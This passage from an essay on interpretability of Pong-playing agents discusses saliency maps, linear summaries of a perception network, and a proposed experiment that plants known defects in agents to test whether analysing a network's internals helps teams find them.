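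However, an account of a network's internals is a hypothesis that needs testing, often with the same edited frames. The saliency maps in Pong were a much cruder tool, but they show how a partial look inside a network can be falsely reassuring. Hsieh and colleagues agree that people should be able to understand why a system is safe, so they summarise the perception network's behaviour in simple linear pieces that an engineer can read. This summary describes how the network's output differs from the truth, but not how the network produces that output.

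Researchers could settle much of this by building Pong agents with known defects, such as a tree that follows the opponent, an extractor that estimates the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and a leaky "ball is near" feature. They could then give three groups of teams equal time to find the defects. The first group would get an equivalent network that plays from pixels, the second would get the tree, the extractor and the true positions, and the third would get the same materials as the second plus tools for analysing the extractor's internals. If the tree didn't help teams find more defects, the critics would be right that the opacity has only moved to the extractor. If the analysis tools exposed defects that comparisons with the true positions missed, that would be a strong reason to examine the extractor's internals.

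Researchers could get further evidence from altered games by measuring an extractor's error on ordinary frames, then checking whether it stays within the same bound when HackAtari recolours objects or freezes the opponent. If it usually does, testing against true positions is probably enough for changes of this kind. If it often doesn't, the important question is whether someone who had analysed the network could have predicted which changes would break it.
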